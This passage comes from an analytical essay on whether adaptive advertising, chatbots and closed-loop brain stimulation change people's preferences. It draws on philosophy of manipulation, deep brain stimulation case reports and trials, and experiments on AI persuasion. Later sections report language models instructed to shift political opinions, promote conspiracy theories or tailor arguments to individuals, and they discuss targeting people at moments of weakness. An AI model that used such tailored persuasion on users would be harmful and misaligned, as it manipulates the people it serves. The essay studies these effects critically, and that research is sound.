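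Most of this information comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring users. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, by the blogger buchodi, provides an outside check by analysing traffic captured from consenting users' phones. One account received six different adverts in six conversations, nearly all closely matched to the topic. Tracking code on shops' websites also sent OpenAI data on which products visitors viewed, and a marker from the original advert click lasted 30 days. The system can therefore measure reactions well after the conversation ends. The analysis could not establish whether earlier chats affected the choice of advert.

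Sponsored Agents, a newer format, change the message as well as which advert a user sees. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* describes how a user who clicks on an advert can chat with an agent that answers from material the brand has chosen. If Ruth objects that foam mattresses are too hot, the agent can respond to her objection.

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to help select the posts and adverts they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram, starting on 16 December in most countries. Someone who chats about hiking in one app might later see an advert for boots in another.

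None of this shows that people's preferences change as a result, since a well-matched advert may only help someone find what they already wanted.

### Would the person accept the process?

Knowing whether an advert responds to the viewer also doesn't settle whether it wrongs her. In an influential objection to persuasive advertising, the philosopher Roger Crisp argues that people generally want not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so a desire created that way conflicts with what they want for themselves. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth argues that this objection is too broad. In one of his examples, Samantha wants to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who gets her to stop by exploiting an unconscious fear. The method bypasses her reason, but she asked to be hypnotised, and it seems wrong to say that her autonomy was violated.

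Aylsworth instead adopts a test from the philosopher John Christman. A desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

Two of Aylsworth's cases involve personalised media. Maya's social media sites use a psychological profile to exploit her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read more varied news, but keeps reading only a few partisan outlets. The site shows him adverts that subtly link varied reading with sex appeal, which he unconsciously craves, and he starts to read more widely. Maya would reject this influence if she understood it, while Ricardo might accept it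 because the site was helping him do what he said he wanted. Aylsworth allows that Ricardo might still object to the method.

The test doesn't separate mass advertising from closed loops. A soft-drink advert that works by associating the drink with youth would fail the test if viewers rejected that association on reflection, even if everyone saw the same advert. Ricardo's adverts, fitted to him alone, might pass. Aylsworth thinks the vast majority of manipulative advertising fails the test, because few people would agree to have their desires altered for someone else's profit.

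It is hard to know what someone would accept once the influence has changed her. In September, Ruth might have refused a process that she accepts by December, because three months of it have changed her standards. Christman's conditions exclude brainwashing, but they may not exclude a slow drift that leaves her fully rational. The problem predates learning systems. Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising encourages people to accept a whole consumer way of life uncritically, so their approval of a particular desire proves little.

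Ruth has to know how a process influenced her before she can judge it, and a closed loop makes this harder. She can watch the mattress advert again and consider how it was meant to persuade her. A sequence of adverts selected for her over several months is much harder to examine. ChatGPT has an "About this ad" panel where users can see why they were shown an advert, but an explanation of one advert would not show Ruth how the whole sequence had changed what she wanted.

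## Standard clinical protocols as a comparison

Before Ruth agreed to sleep therapy, she could have read the whole manual. Her doctor could have told her what each week's exercises were for and how earlier patients had done. Nobody could have described the video feed to her this way in advance, because what it showed her in week four depended partly on what she watched in week three.

A standard clinical protocol is a treatment procedure that clinicians set in advance, test on groups of patients and apply in the same way to each eligible patient. Some protocols are designed to change what people want, as adverts are, and others change it by accident.

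### The parts of a protocol

Ruth's doctor first checks that she is eligible, for example that her insomnia has lasted for months and that she doesn't have a breathing disorder that needs other treatment. The manual gives the steps and their order. Researchers who test the course choose the outcome beforehand, such as a score on a sleep questionnaire, so they can't later pick whichever measure happened to improve. They randomly assign patients to the course or to something else, then compare the groups' average scores. Ruth hears about the likely benefits and risks, and she can refuse.

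A course that works well on average may still not suit Ruth. If it fails her, her result may help researchers improve the next edition, but her own treatment will be over by then. The fixed format also puts some people off. *Adaptive Elements in Internet-Delivered Psychological Treatment Systems* (Mukhiya, Wake and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that 90% of such treatments present their material in a set order, and a survey in which some participants found the weekly text modules long, tiring and inflexible.

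Real manuals often include feedback. In one common sleep exercise, the patient keeps a diary and at first spends only about as long in bed as she normally sleeps. Once she is asleep for 85 or 90% of her time in bed, the therapist lets her go to bed fifteen minutes earlier. This part of the therapy is closed-loop but, like the breathing app, it follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn.

Deep brain stimulation is a more drastic treatment. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders, such as Parkinson's disease, that drugs no longer control well enough. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest. In the conventional form, the stimulator delivers current at constant settings whether the patient is stiff, asleep or at the peak of a drug dose. At visits, a specialist asks how she has been, examines her and may change the strength or frequency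 of the current. This feedback loop is slow, and it runs through a person who can ask the patient what she wants from the treatment and hear her objections.

### A fixed treatment that changed a taste

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B, a Dutchman who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, at age 59, he received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six weeks his doctors had found settings that eased his anxiety, and they then added a standardised course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Within six months his score on a scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

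At about that time he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. Music had never mattered much to him, and for decades he had liked the same Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. After that he bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

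Mr B.'s new taste was a preference in the full sense, because it lasted and changed how he ranked his options. The stimulator collected no data about what he listened to, and its settings didn't depend on his listening. If the treatment caused the change, a person's preferences can change greatly without a system that learns.

It is less certain how far the current itself was responsible. *The 'Johnny Cash' compulsion*, an undated abstract that appears to describe the same man, reports that he kept listening only to Cash when researchers switched the stimulation off without his knowledge. This conflicts with the evidence from the flat batteries. Discover Magazine called that evidence an anecdote and suggested that any effective treatment might have had the same result. Mantione and colleagues consider whether Mr B.'s new confidence drew him to Cash. He had started calling himself "Mr. B.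 II", an improved version of himself. If so, a fixed treatment still changed his taste, though less directly. With a single patient, coincidence is also possible.

Changes like this don't seem to be the usual result. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 people with Parkinson's disease said which of their characteristics they most feared losing. After treatment, they and their care partners rated those characteristics as stronger. However, *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of interview research, found some reports of changed preferences and personality, particularly among people receiving continuous stimulation.

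### When the treatment affects the patient's judgement

A treatment that changes what people want can also change how they judge the treatment. Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after starting deep brain stimulation. He ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. Adjusting the stimulation restored his judgement but left him bedridden, and his doctors found no setting that gave him both a clear mind and acceptable movement. They asked him to choose between these outcomes with the stimulation off, when they considered him competent. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

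Leentjens and colleagues report that the patient's competence changed depending on whether the device was on or off. They don't report that he reached opposite decisions about the treatment, so their account doesn't support reading the case as a disagreement between two selves. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* warns that claims about which state felt authentic to him are a philosopher's interpretation, not his own testimony. *No going back?* concludes that he was able to make his own decision only because his doctors could reverse the mania.

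In a harder case, the patient is competent both with and without stimulation but gives different answers about whether to continue it. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical patient who welcomes her new desires while the current is on and asks for more stimulation. When the effects wear off, those desires horrify her and she withdraws her consent.

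Meier and D'Sa (2025) propose in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that doctors offer to ask such patients about any later treatment twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. In their fictional example, a woman with bowel cancer refuses a demanding operation while her stimulator is on and lowering her mood, but feels able to face it when the device is off. She understands the options equally well both times. Her doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer, or her earliest. They could also record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or redesign the treatments on offer until she picks the same one in both states.

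Meier and D'Sa don't say which of these is best, because that depends on what makes a preference authentic. A stimulator can become part of who someone is over the years, so the answer a patient gives with the device off isn't automatically the authentic one. She also has no neutral state from which to compare her two answers.

Still, doctors can at least ask a patient the same question with stimulation on and with it off. This check is imperfect, because the patient remembers what she thought in the other state and some effects on the brain may be permanent. Ruth can't check her new bedtime this way. If she stops using the feed tonight, she will still have the taste she acquired over three months when she considers whether she minds having acquired it.

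### Stimulation that follows a brain signal

Adaptive deep brain stimulation closes the feedback loop inside the body. The electrodes that deliver the current also record nearby electrical activity. In many people with Parkinson's disease, a rhythm in this activity of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second tends to strengthen when symptoms get worse and weaken when medication takes effect. The stimulator can use the strength of this rhythm as a rough sign of when the patient needs more current.

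Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how clinicians set up one such device. The clinician first finds the highest safe current at which side effects stay minimal, and the lowest that still controls the symptoms. The device must keep the current between these limits. The clinician then measures the brain rhythm at different levels of current and uses the results to set the thresholds.

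With two thresholds, the device gradually raises the current when the rhythm is above the upper one and lowers it when the rhythm is below the lower one. It leaves the current alone when the rhythm is between the two. By default, the current takes two and a half minutes to rise and five to fall. With a single threshold, the device moves the current towards one limit or the other within a quarter of a second. For up to two months, the clinician revises the limits and thresholds based on how the patient is doing, and the patient can return to her old continuous settings at any time.

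The main long-term trial is reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025). It enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. According to *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, a summary by the device's manufacturer, Medtronic, 23 left before the evaluation, mostly for personal reasons or because they didn't meet the screening criteria. Of the 45 who remained, 40 tried the two-threshold mode for a month and 35 the single-threshold mode, including 30 who tried both. Participants could then spend ten more months in the mode they preferred.

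The main outcome was "on-time", the hours in a day when symptoms are under control without troublesome involuntary movements, which patients recorded in a diary. A patient counted as a success if her on-time fell by less than two hours a day compared with continuous stimulation, and the trial's target was success in at least half the participants. The success rate was 91% in the two-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode. But the researchers set the two-hour limit after the fact, and success means only that a patient did not get much worse on this measure.

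Patients in the two-threshold mode also gained an average of 1.3 hours of good on-time a day. They knew they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations may have affected the diaries, and Medtronic acknowledges that it can't conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior. A blinded pilot trial gives more direct support. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, by Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, reports better results with adaptive stimulation. In Bronte-Stewart and colleagues' trial, nearly all the side effects of stimulation ended during the setup and adjustment phase, and the device caused no serious adverse events.

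After the evaluation, 44 of the 45 patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Medtronic describes this as 98% preferring it, but the published paper, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD*, reports only that more than two thirds had a "strong" or "somewhat" preference for it over their previous settings. Someone with no strong view might also stay on the newer setting. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients who also knew which form they were receiving, six chose to stay on it.

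These preferences are about the treatment, and the trial did not test whether adaptive stimulation changed what patients wanted in the rest of their lives. The device also did not learn their preferences. It responds to a brain rhythm by a fixed rule, as a thermostat responds to temperature. The clinician learns patients' preferences at visits and can take into account things the rhythm doesn't show, such as a patient's willingness to accept more tremor in return for clearer speech.

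### Prompts on a phone

Phone-based treatments can adapt by choosing when to interrupt someone. Suppose a sleep app offers Ruth a ten-minute relaxation exercise. A simple version reminds her at ten o'clock if she hasn't done it yet. A version that learns might start by choosing at random each evening whether to prompt her at seven, at ten, or not at all.

Suppose, using invented figures, she does the exercise at ten o'clock on 60% of evenings with a prompt and 50% without one. At seven, she does it on 40% of evenings with a prompt and 10% without. The app will choose seven if it compares prompted with unprompted evenings, because a prompt makes more difference then. But if it only counts exercises that follow a prompt, it will settle on ten. Online advertisers who rely on counting clicks have the same problem.

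Such an app learns when Ruth is willing to respond, which the stimulator does not learn about its patient. The app still uses this to deliver an exercise she signed up for. If the company instead rewarded the app for how often she opened it, the app could learn by the same method to keep her awake.

Most adaptive treatments that Mukhiya and colleagues reviewed were simpler than this. Their review covered 31 studies published up to January 2020, which tested websites, phone apps and a computer game. Most of the treatments used fixed rules, usually to change the content or the therapist's feedback messages. The studies didn't report how much these changes contributed to the results, so they don't show whether the adaptation itself helped patients.

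### Systems that learn from their patients

Some medical devices and their users adapt to each other. A brain-computer interface, for example, translates brain signals into actions, such as moving a robotic arm. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) reviews this and similar technology. The translating algorithm, called the decoder, learns what the user's signals mean, and the user learns to produce signals that work better with the decoder. The user acquires a skill, but her preferences need not change, since she wanted to move the arm from the start.

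The risk grows when a device starts to complete what its user is trying to do. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, uses "neuroadaptive overfitting" for the resulting failure, in which a system keeps adjusting its assistance to improve a short-term sign of success while setting back a long-term goal. For example, someone who can't speak might use an interface that finishes her sentences. Correcting them is tiring, so she accepts ones that are nearly right. If the system treats quick acceptance as success, it may drift towards fluent sentences that she didn't quite mean. Similarly, a robotic aid might make a stroke patient's movements smoother by doing more of the work, depriving her of the effort she needs to recover.

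Nagarajan's definition of overfitting requires a device's behaviour to change over repeated use, so a fixed device that helps too much doesn't overfit. Nagarajan proposes that systems act quickly only when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, and otherwise ask for confirmation or hand back control. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but it suggests a workable test: keep the user's decoded signals the same, vary only the assistance, and compare the short-term measure with a lasting goal chosen beforehand. A clinic usually has such a goal, because a protocol has to state one. To run the test on Ruth's feed, someone would first have to decide what the feed is supposed to do for her.

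### How thorough the outside checks are

Medical trials put more checks between a device and its user than a video service does. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, a trial with five patients, the researchers needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration and an ethics board, and the patients consented after several conversations about the risks. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues' trial also had an independent committee that monitored safety. Software that changes after approval raises further questions for regulators.

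These checks focus on physical harm and symptoms. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices, most of them for epilepsy or movement disorders. Of these, 56 discussed adverse effects, but only one included a dedicated ethics assessment. Most reported that patients had consented, but only five examined how patients reached their decision. None evaluated whether the device affected a patient's sense of identity. The review covers only what was published, and researchers may have discussed more with their patients than they reported. Even so, a change like Mr B.'s could easily have gone unrecorded in these studies.

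Consent similarly fails to cover changes in preference that nobody can foresee. Mr B. agreed to treatment for his obsessions, and nobody could have warned him that it would make him a fan of Johnny Cash. But he had agreed to an attempt to relieve a particular illness, and even as he changed, his doctors could judge the treatment by whether it relieved that illness.

Deep brain stimulation can affect a person powerfully, and its adaptive form adjusts to her brain activity from moment to moment. Such treatment can still have a fixed aim, informed consent and outside checks. A strong effect or a close fit to the user is therefore not enough to make a feed different in kind from medicine.

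## Individualisation

A clinician who adjusts a brain stimulator for one patient tailors it to her far more closely than any advert is tailored to its viewers, and most people would call that good care. Close tailoring might still change the nature of commercial influence, where the company and its customer can want different things.

### Four grades of fit

A message can fit its audience more or less closely. A mattress company could choose among four grades:

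| Grade | What the company sends | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| One message for all | The same advert to every viewer | Nothing about any particular viewer |
| One per group | A version about back pain to people over 60, and one about price to students | Which group each person belongs to |
| One per person | A version for Ruth about her usual worry, that foam is too hot | Ruth's record |
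| One per person per moment | That version at one in the morning, when her phone shows that she is awake | Ruth's record and what she is doing now |

No sharp line separates a group from a person. If the company keeps dividing its audience by age, town and sleeping problem, some groups will eventually have one member. To fit a message to the moment, the company also has to keep observing Ruth. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes a similar distinction for chatbots, which can adapt to the immediate context, to a person's goals during a session, or to stable characteristics learned over a long period.

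Individual fit and a closed loop can each exist without the other. The company could fit a letter to Ruth without a closed loop by basing it on a questionnaire she filled in last year and sending her the same letter every month, whatever she did. The mail-order companies that counted coupons had a closed loop without individual fit, because they learned from every reply but printed the same advert for everybody.

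### Choosing the person and choosing the pitch

Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, separates two practices that are both called personalised advertising. In the first, which made up most online advertising at the time, a company uses people's data to choose which of its finished adverts are relevant to each person. In the second, the company adapts the pitch itself to the person. Calo describes research by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues on "persuasion profiling", in which software works out what sort of appeal moves a particular customer. Someone who tends to follow the crowd sees toothpaste described as a best seller, while someone who worries about missing out reads that supplies are limited. In morphing, a related technique, a website changes its layout to suit impulsive or deliberate visitors, or people who prefer pictures to text. This might make the site easier to use, but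 Calo points out that its designers measure success by the likelihood of a sale.

People chosen as the audience for an ad may already want the product. Tailoring the pitch to each person is more likely to change preferences, though it too may only speed up a purchase the customer had already planned.

### The case that fit changes the influence

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein pointed out that people in a cafeteria tend to take the food at eye level, so whoever arranges the shelves influences what people eat. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every visitor. Websites and apps already do this by changing which options they show and how they present them, both from user to user and over time for the same user. Susser calls these settings "adaptive choice architectures".

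Susser gives the example of an app for fitness trackers. When a user had taken fewer steps than usual, the app showed a graph of the drop next to a list of ten healthy work habits. One of the ten items was an advert for a $40 sleep programme.

A shared cafeteria has to be a compromise. If putting salad at eye level influences most visitors but not the rest, the manager can't try something else on the rest without moving the salad for everyone. A cafeteria that rearranged itself for each visitor wouldn't have this limit, so fewer people would escape its influence just because one arrangement didn't work on them.

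Calo makes a similar argument about weaknesses. Psychologists have documented several dozen biases, though these are average tendencies. In one experiment, a casual-looking website made people more likely to admit to things like cheating, but some participants were unaffected. A company could measure each customer's biases separately. For example, to see how far an arbitrary number pulls a customer's estimates, it could mention a high number before asking her to guess the population of France and a low one before asking about England.

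The company could also choose when to approach each customer. Calo cites a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". He imagines a man who is trying not to snack and gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least able to resist. The law often gives extra protection to groups it considers vulnerable, such as children and the elderly, but almost anyone is vulnerable for a short time under the right conditions. If companies could find or create those conditions for each customer, Calo argues, the distinction between ordinary and vulnerable consumers would collapse.

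Shops have long exploited biases, as when they charge $9.99 instead of $10, but these tricks cost each customer little and don't work on many people. Calo worries that if such tricks were tailored to individuals beyond some threshold, nobody would be reliably safe from them, and companies would then owe customers new duties. He admits that parts of this are speculative. He also relied on research suggesting that making decisions uses up willpower, but later large replications have found little or no such effect. People can still have weak moments for other reasons, such as pain or loneliness.

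Tailoring a service closely to one person can benefit that person. Calo gives the example of a hotel chain that remembers to give a guest a hypoallergenic pillow. A chatbot trained to please the average user may serve people with unusual needs badly, which is the main argument for personalising it.

### Holmen's argument that the two are on a par

Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, argues that personalised advertising is no greater threat to autonomy than generic advertising. By autonomy he means, roughly, a person's ability to work out what she has reason to do and then do it. He compares two retailers, each with a bread maker that isn't selling. The generic retailer emails adverts to random addresses. The personalising retailer emails only people whose data suggest they are likely to buy a bread maker, and shows them the bread maker more prominently on its website. Holmen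 considers several reasons for thinking the second retailer worse and rejects them all.

One objection is that the retailer predicted people's preferences without their consent. Holmen replies with the example of a shop assistant who remembers that a regular customer always buys shoes with laces. When the customer buys a pair that comes without any, the assistant offers him some. The assistant has predicted his preferences without asking, and has done nothing wrong. This shows that prediction alone is harmless, but it doesn't cover how the predictor got the information. The assistant saw the earlier purchases in the shop, whereas an advertiser may have bought its data from a company the customer has never heard of. Holmen deliberately leaves privacy, harm and exploitation aside, so his conclusion is only about autonomy.

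Another objection is that personalised adverts narrow what people see. Someone who buys golf clubs may get adverts for more golf equipment and none for climbing gear. Holmen answers that nobody chooses with full information, and that a person who knows of every product but one can still choose freely. She can also still buy other products, because an advert for one shampoo doesn't remove the others from the shops. She may even learn from the advert about a shampoo she hadn't known existed.

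That is convincing for a single advert but less so for Ruth's feed, where one ranking supplies all of the evening's options and the lectures on caffeine stop appearing. Holmen accepts that people's beliefs about their options may matter to their autonomy, but says it is an empirical question whether personalised adverts ever make people believe they have no alternatives.

Holmen then changes the story to cover exploited biases. Both retailers now bring out an expensive deluxe bread maker and always show it first, hoping to make the ordinary one look cheap. He argues that if this trick undermines the autonomy of likely buyers, it also undermines the autonomy of people at random addresses. In Calo's more worrying case, the retailer knows which biases affect each customer most and when. Holmen tends to agree that a purchase obtained this way isn't fully autonomous, but he thinks the same complaint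 applies to generic adverts that exploit common biases.

Holmen argues that a personalised trick need not be harder to spot, because either retailer could add a notice saying that its adverts exploit biases, and the biases are the same familiar ones. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls data-driven personal influences "hypernudges", argues that the algorithms behind them are too opaque for people to see what is being exploited. Holmen imagines an algorithm that rewrites an advert to exploit any of a hundred biases and then sends it to a random list of people. This algorithm would be just as opaque without tailoring the advert to anyone, so he attributes the opacity to the algorithm rather than to personalisation.

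Tailoring an influence to each person can make it harder to detect, even when every bias it uses is well known. When thousands of people receive the same advert, they can discuss it, and a journalist who works out the trick can explain it to all of them. If each person receives a different version, exposing one reveals less about the others.

The last objection is that personalised advertising could reduce the autonomy of more people. The deluxe bread maker in the generic advert will not sway everyone who sees it. More people would be swayed if each customer instead received the trick that worked best on her, at the time it worked best. Holmen agrees that this would be a good reason to consider personalised advertising worse, but he replies that nobody has yet shown that companies can personalise adverts well enough to beat generic ones. He also cites research from 2019 in which adverts became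 less effective when people recognised that the adverts used personal information inappropriately.

Holmen thinks this leaves his opponents with three unattractive options. They can rely on the intuition that personalised adverts are worse. They can condemn both kinds of advert, but then they must explain why they don't also condemn, for example, a cleverly laid-out shop. Or they can give up the objection based on autonomy and find another, such as harm.

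Holmen's argument covers less than it first seems to. The retailers in his original pair of cases differ in whom they address and how they arrange the website, but nothing suggests that their adverts differ. Neither retailer changes its next advert because of how a customer reacted to the last. So even if two single adverts are on a par, a broadcast may not be on a par with thirty adverts in a row, each chosen because the previous one worked. Holmen could reply that the effect of a long broadcast campaign also builds up. The disagreement then depends largely on how much more effective adverts are when they are fitted to individuals, which he leaves to experiments.

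### What the experiments found

The largest experiments tested political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models were instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

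The researchers personalised the models in three ways. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third method, a second model used all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

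The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds, because even an "unpersonalised" chatbot responds to what the person types. In another of their comparisons, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The chatbot's responsiveness may account for some of this advantage, but so may the extra time and information, and the experiments don't separate these.

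A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. But agreement with a political statement reflects both beliefs and preferences, so this doesn't show how much people's preferences had changed.

A smaller study at first seemed to show that personal information made a large difference. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged short debates on questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Each of the 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without them. GPT-4 without the facts did not do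 statistically significantly better than the humans. Humans with the facts did slightly worse than those without them, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Comparing the informed GPT-4 with the uninformed one isolates the effect of personalisation. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* in September 2026 because of a calculation error. They now estimate that giving GPT-4 the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The true effect could therefore be large or zero, and they advise caution about crediting the result to personalisation.

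Both studies involved short conversations. A chatbot that remembers its user might have more effect over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. The 992 participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

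Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect on most of the study's measures. In all three groups, they felt closer to the chatbot over the days of the study and rated it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot had any information about the participant. Repeated exposure explained more of the rise than personalisation did, but every group used a chatbot, so some of the rise may reflect people getting used to the task.

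The rate at which people shared personal information rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But on the first day the remembering chatbot had nothing to remember and differed only in its instructions, which may explain the result.

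The finding closest to a change of preference was about asking other people for advice. Over the week, participants whose chatbot had no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, as did those whose chatbot remembered them. Participants whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. If the chatbot caused the decline, a system that retains nothing about its users from one day to the next can still affect whom they want to ask for advice, and personalisation based on a questionnaire may protect against this.

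The clearest effect of fit comes from an experiment on financial advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank shares in three drug companies, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers had chosen shares with no obvious best order and assigned the chatbot a ranking to defend before each conversation. For half the participants, the chatbot tied every reply to their lives, such as their job, income, household or values. Separately, it matched its conversational style to the personality of half the participants. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same throughout.

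Among people who heard arguments tied to their own lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Their odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking were about twice as high. Yet they rated its ranking as no more correct than the others did (5.42 out of 7, against 5.38), and there was no reliable difference in how much the two groups trusted or liked the chatbot. Those who heard the personal arguments said they felt more influenced, so they were at least partly aware of the effect. Matching people's conversational style had no reliable effect on their decisions.

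### Why the results differ

The experimenters used the word "personalised" for quite different treatments. Rahman and colleagues required the chatbot to connect each argument to a fact about the participant. GPT-4 in the debates had six broad facts and only a sentence or two per turn to use them. The relationship chatbot was not assigned a position to argue for, so its results could show less about how a profile helps a persuader.

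The decisions also differed in how easily they could change. Someone choosing among three similar shares may have only a weak preference, which a small push can reverse. A political opinion may have years of argument and loyalty behind it. The financial experiment offers some support for this explanation. Personal arguments changed how participants ranked the companies, but made no detectable difference to their ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each one. If the researchers had recorded only those ratings, as the political experiments recorded only agreement, they would have concluded that personalisation had no effect.

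Exposure time is unlikely to explain the gap, because the strongest effect came from a conversation of at most ten minutes, while the five-day trial found mostly null results. But the financial experiment measured people's rankings immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the new rankings lasted, as preferences would.

None of these systems spent months learning which appeals worked on one person, as a persuasion profile would. The chatbot with a memory came closest, but it stored facts about its users and kept no record of which arguments had persuaded them. The systems also didn't choose when to approach people. The participants were paid volunteers, and none received an offer at a moment picked because they were tired or upset. The results therefore count against the idea that a profile makes any persuader much stronger, but they leave Calo's claim about weak moments untested.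 To test it, researchers could send people the same offer either at a random hour or at the hour when they seemed, based on their data, least able to resist, and count how many bought something they later regretted.

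## Speed

A system can reach someone at her weakest hour only if it detects that hour before it passes. A television campaign is too slow to do this, but a phone app may be fast enough. Speed therefore seems a plausible way to distinguish the newer systems from the older ones, though a system can be fast in one respect and slow in another.

### Three rates

The update rate is how often a system revises its behaviour in response to new data. The action rate is how often its actions reach the person. The drift rate is how fast that person's preferences change.

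These rates can differ. The single-threshold brain stimulator adjusts its current within a quarter of a second, but its rule stays the same until a clinician changes it. An advertiser's software might revise its estimates with every click in the country but reach Ruth only once a week. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system for sending health prompts that updates about as often as its users' habits change. It sorts people into segments, partly by their health behaviour, and moves them between segments as that behaviour changes from day to day. Preferences usually drift more slowly than any of this. Ruth's bedtime preference took three months to change, and in that time the feed could have shown her thousands of clips.

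A system that acts often mainly gives people less time to reflect. If the next video starts after five seconds, Ruth has only that long to decide whether she wants it, whereas weekly therapy gives her six days to think about the last session.

A rushed decision leaves no time to ask others for advice. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Christiano imagines needing urgent medical treatment while knowing little about medicine. A recommender run by someone who sells expensive treatments might almost determine the choice. Christiano thinks most people are protected in such cases by a network of better-informed people they can ask. But a conscientious doctor can present the same urgent choice fairly, so hurry makes a patient vulnerable without making every influence on her manipulative.

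Correction from outside is even slower, because someone must first find out what the system did. An audit that takes six months may describe a version the company has already replaced. Corrections can work when they reach people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it rose, and a later correction reversed the effect. But the researchers had written the model's instructions, so they knew what to correct. A taste for rain videos is harder to correct because it doesn't rest on a false statement.

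Slow drift causes a different problem. Ruth had three months to reflect, but her wants never changed enough in a single night to make her do so. A friend who sees her twice a year might notice the change before she does.

### The hypernudge

Placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria is an ordinary nudge, the same for every customer until someone moves the salad. Yeung (2017) argues in *'Hypernudge'* that nudges based on large amounts of data are far more powerful because they are networked, continuously updated, dynamic and pervasive. Each one may be an ordinary nudge, but the next depends on how the person responded.

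Christiano's example of a hypernudge is map directions that recalculate when the driver takes a wrong turn. The directions update within seconds and guide the driver at every junction, but she still wants to go to the same place. A system can therefore update and act frequently without changing a person's preferences.

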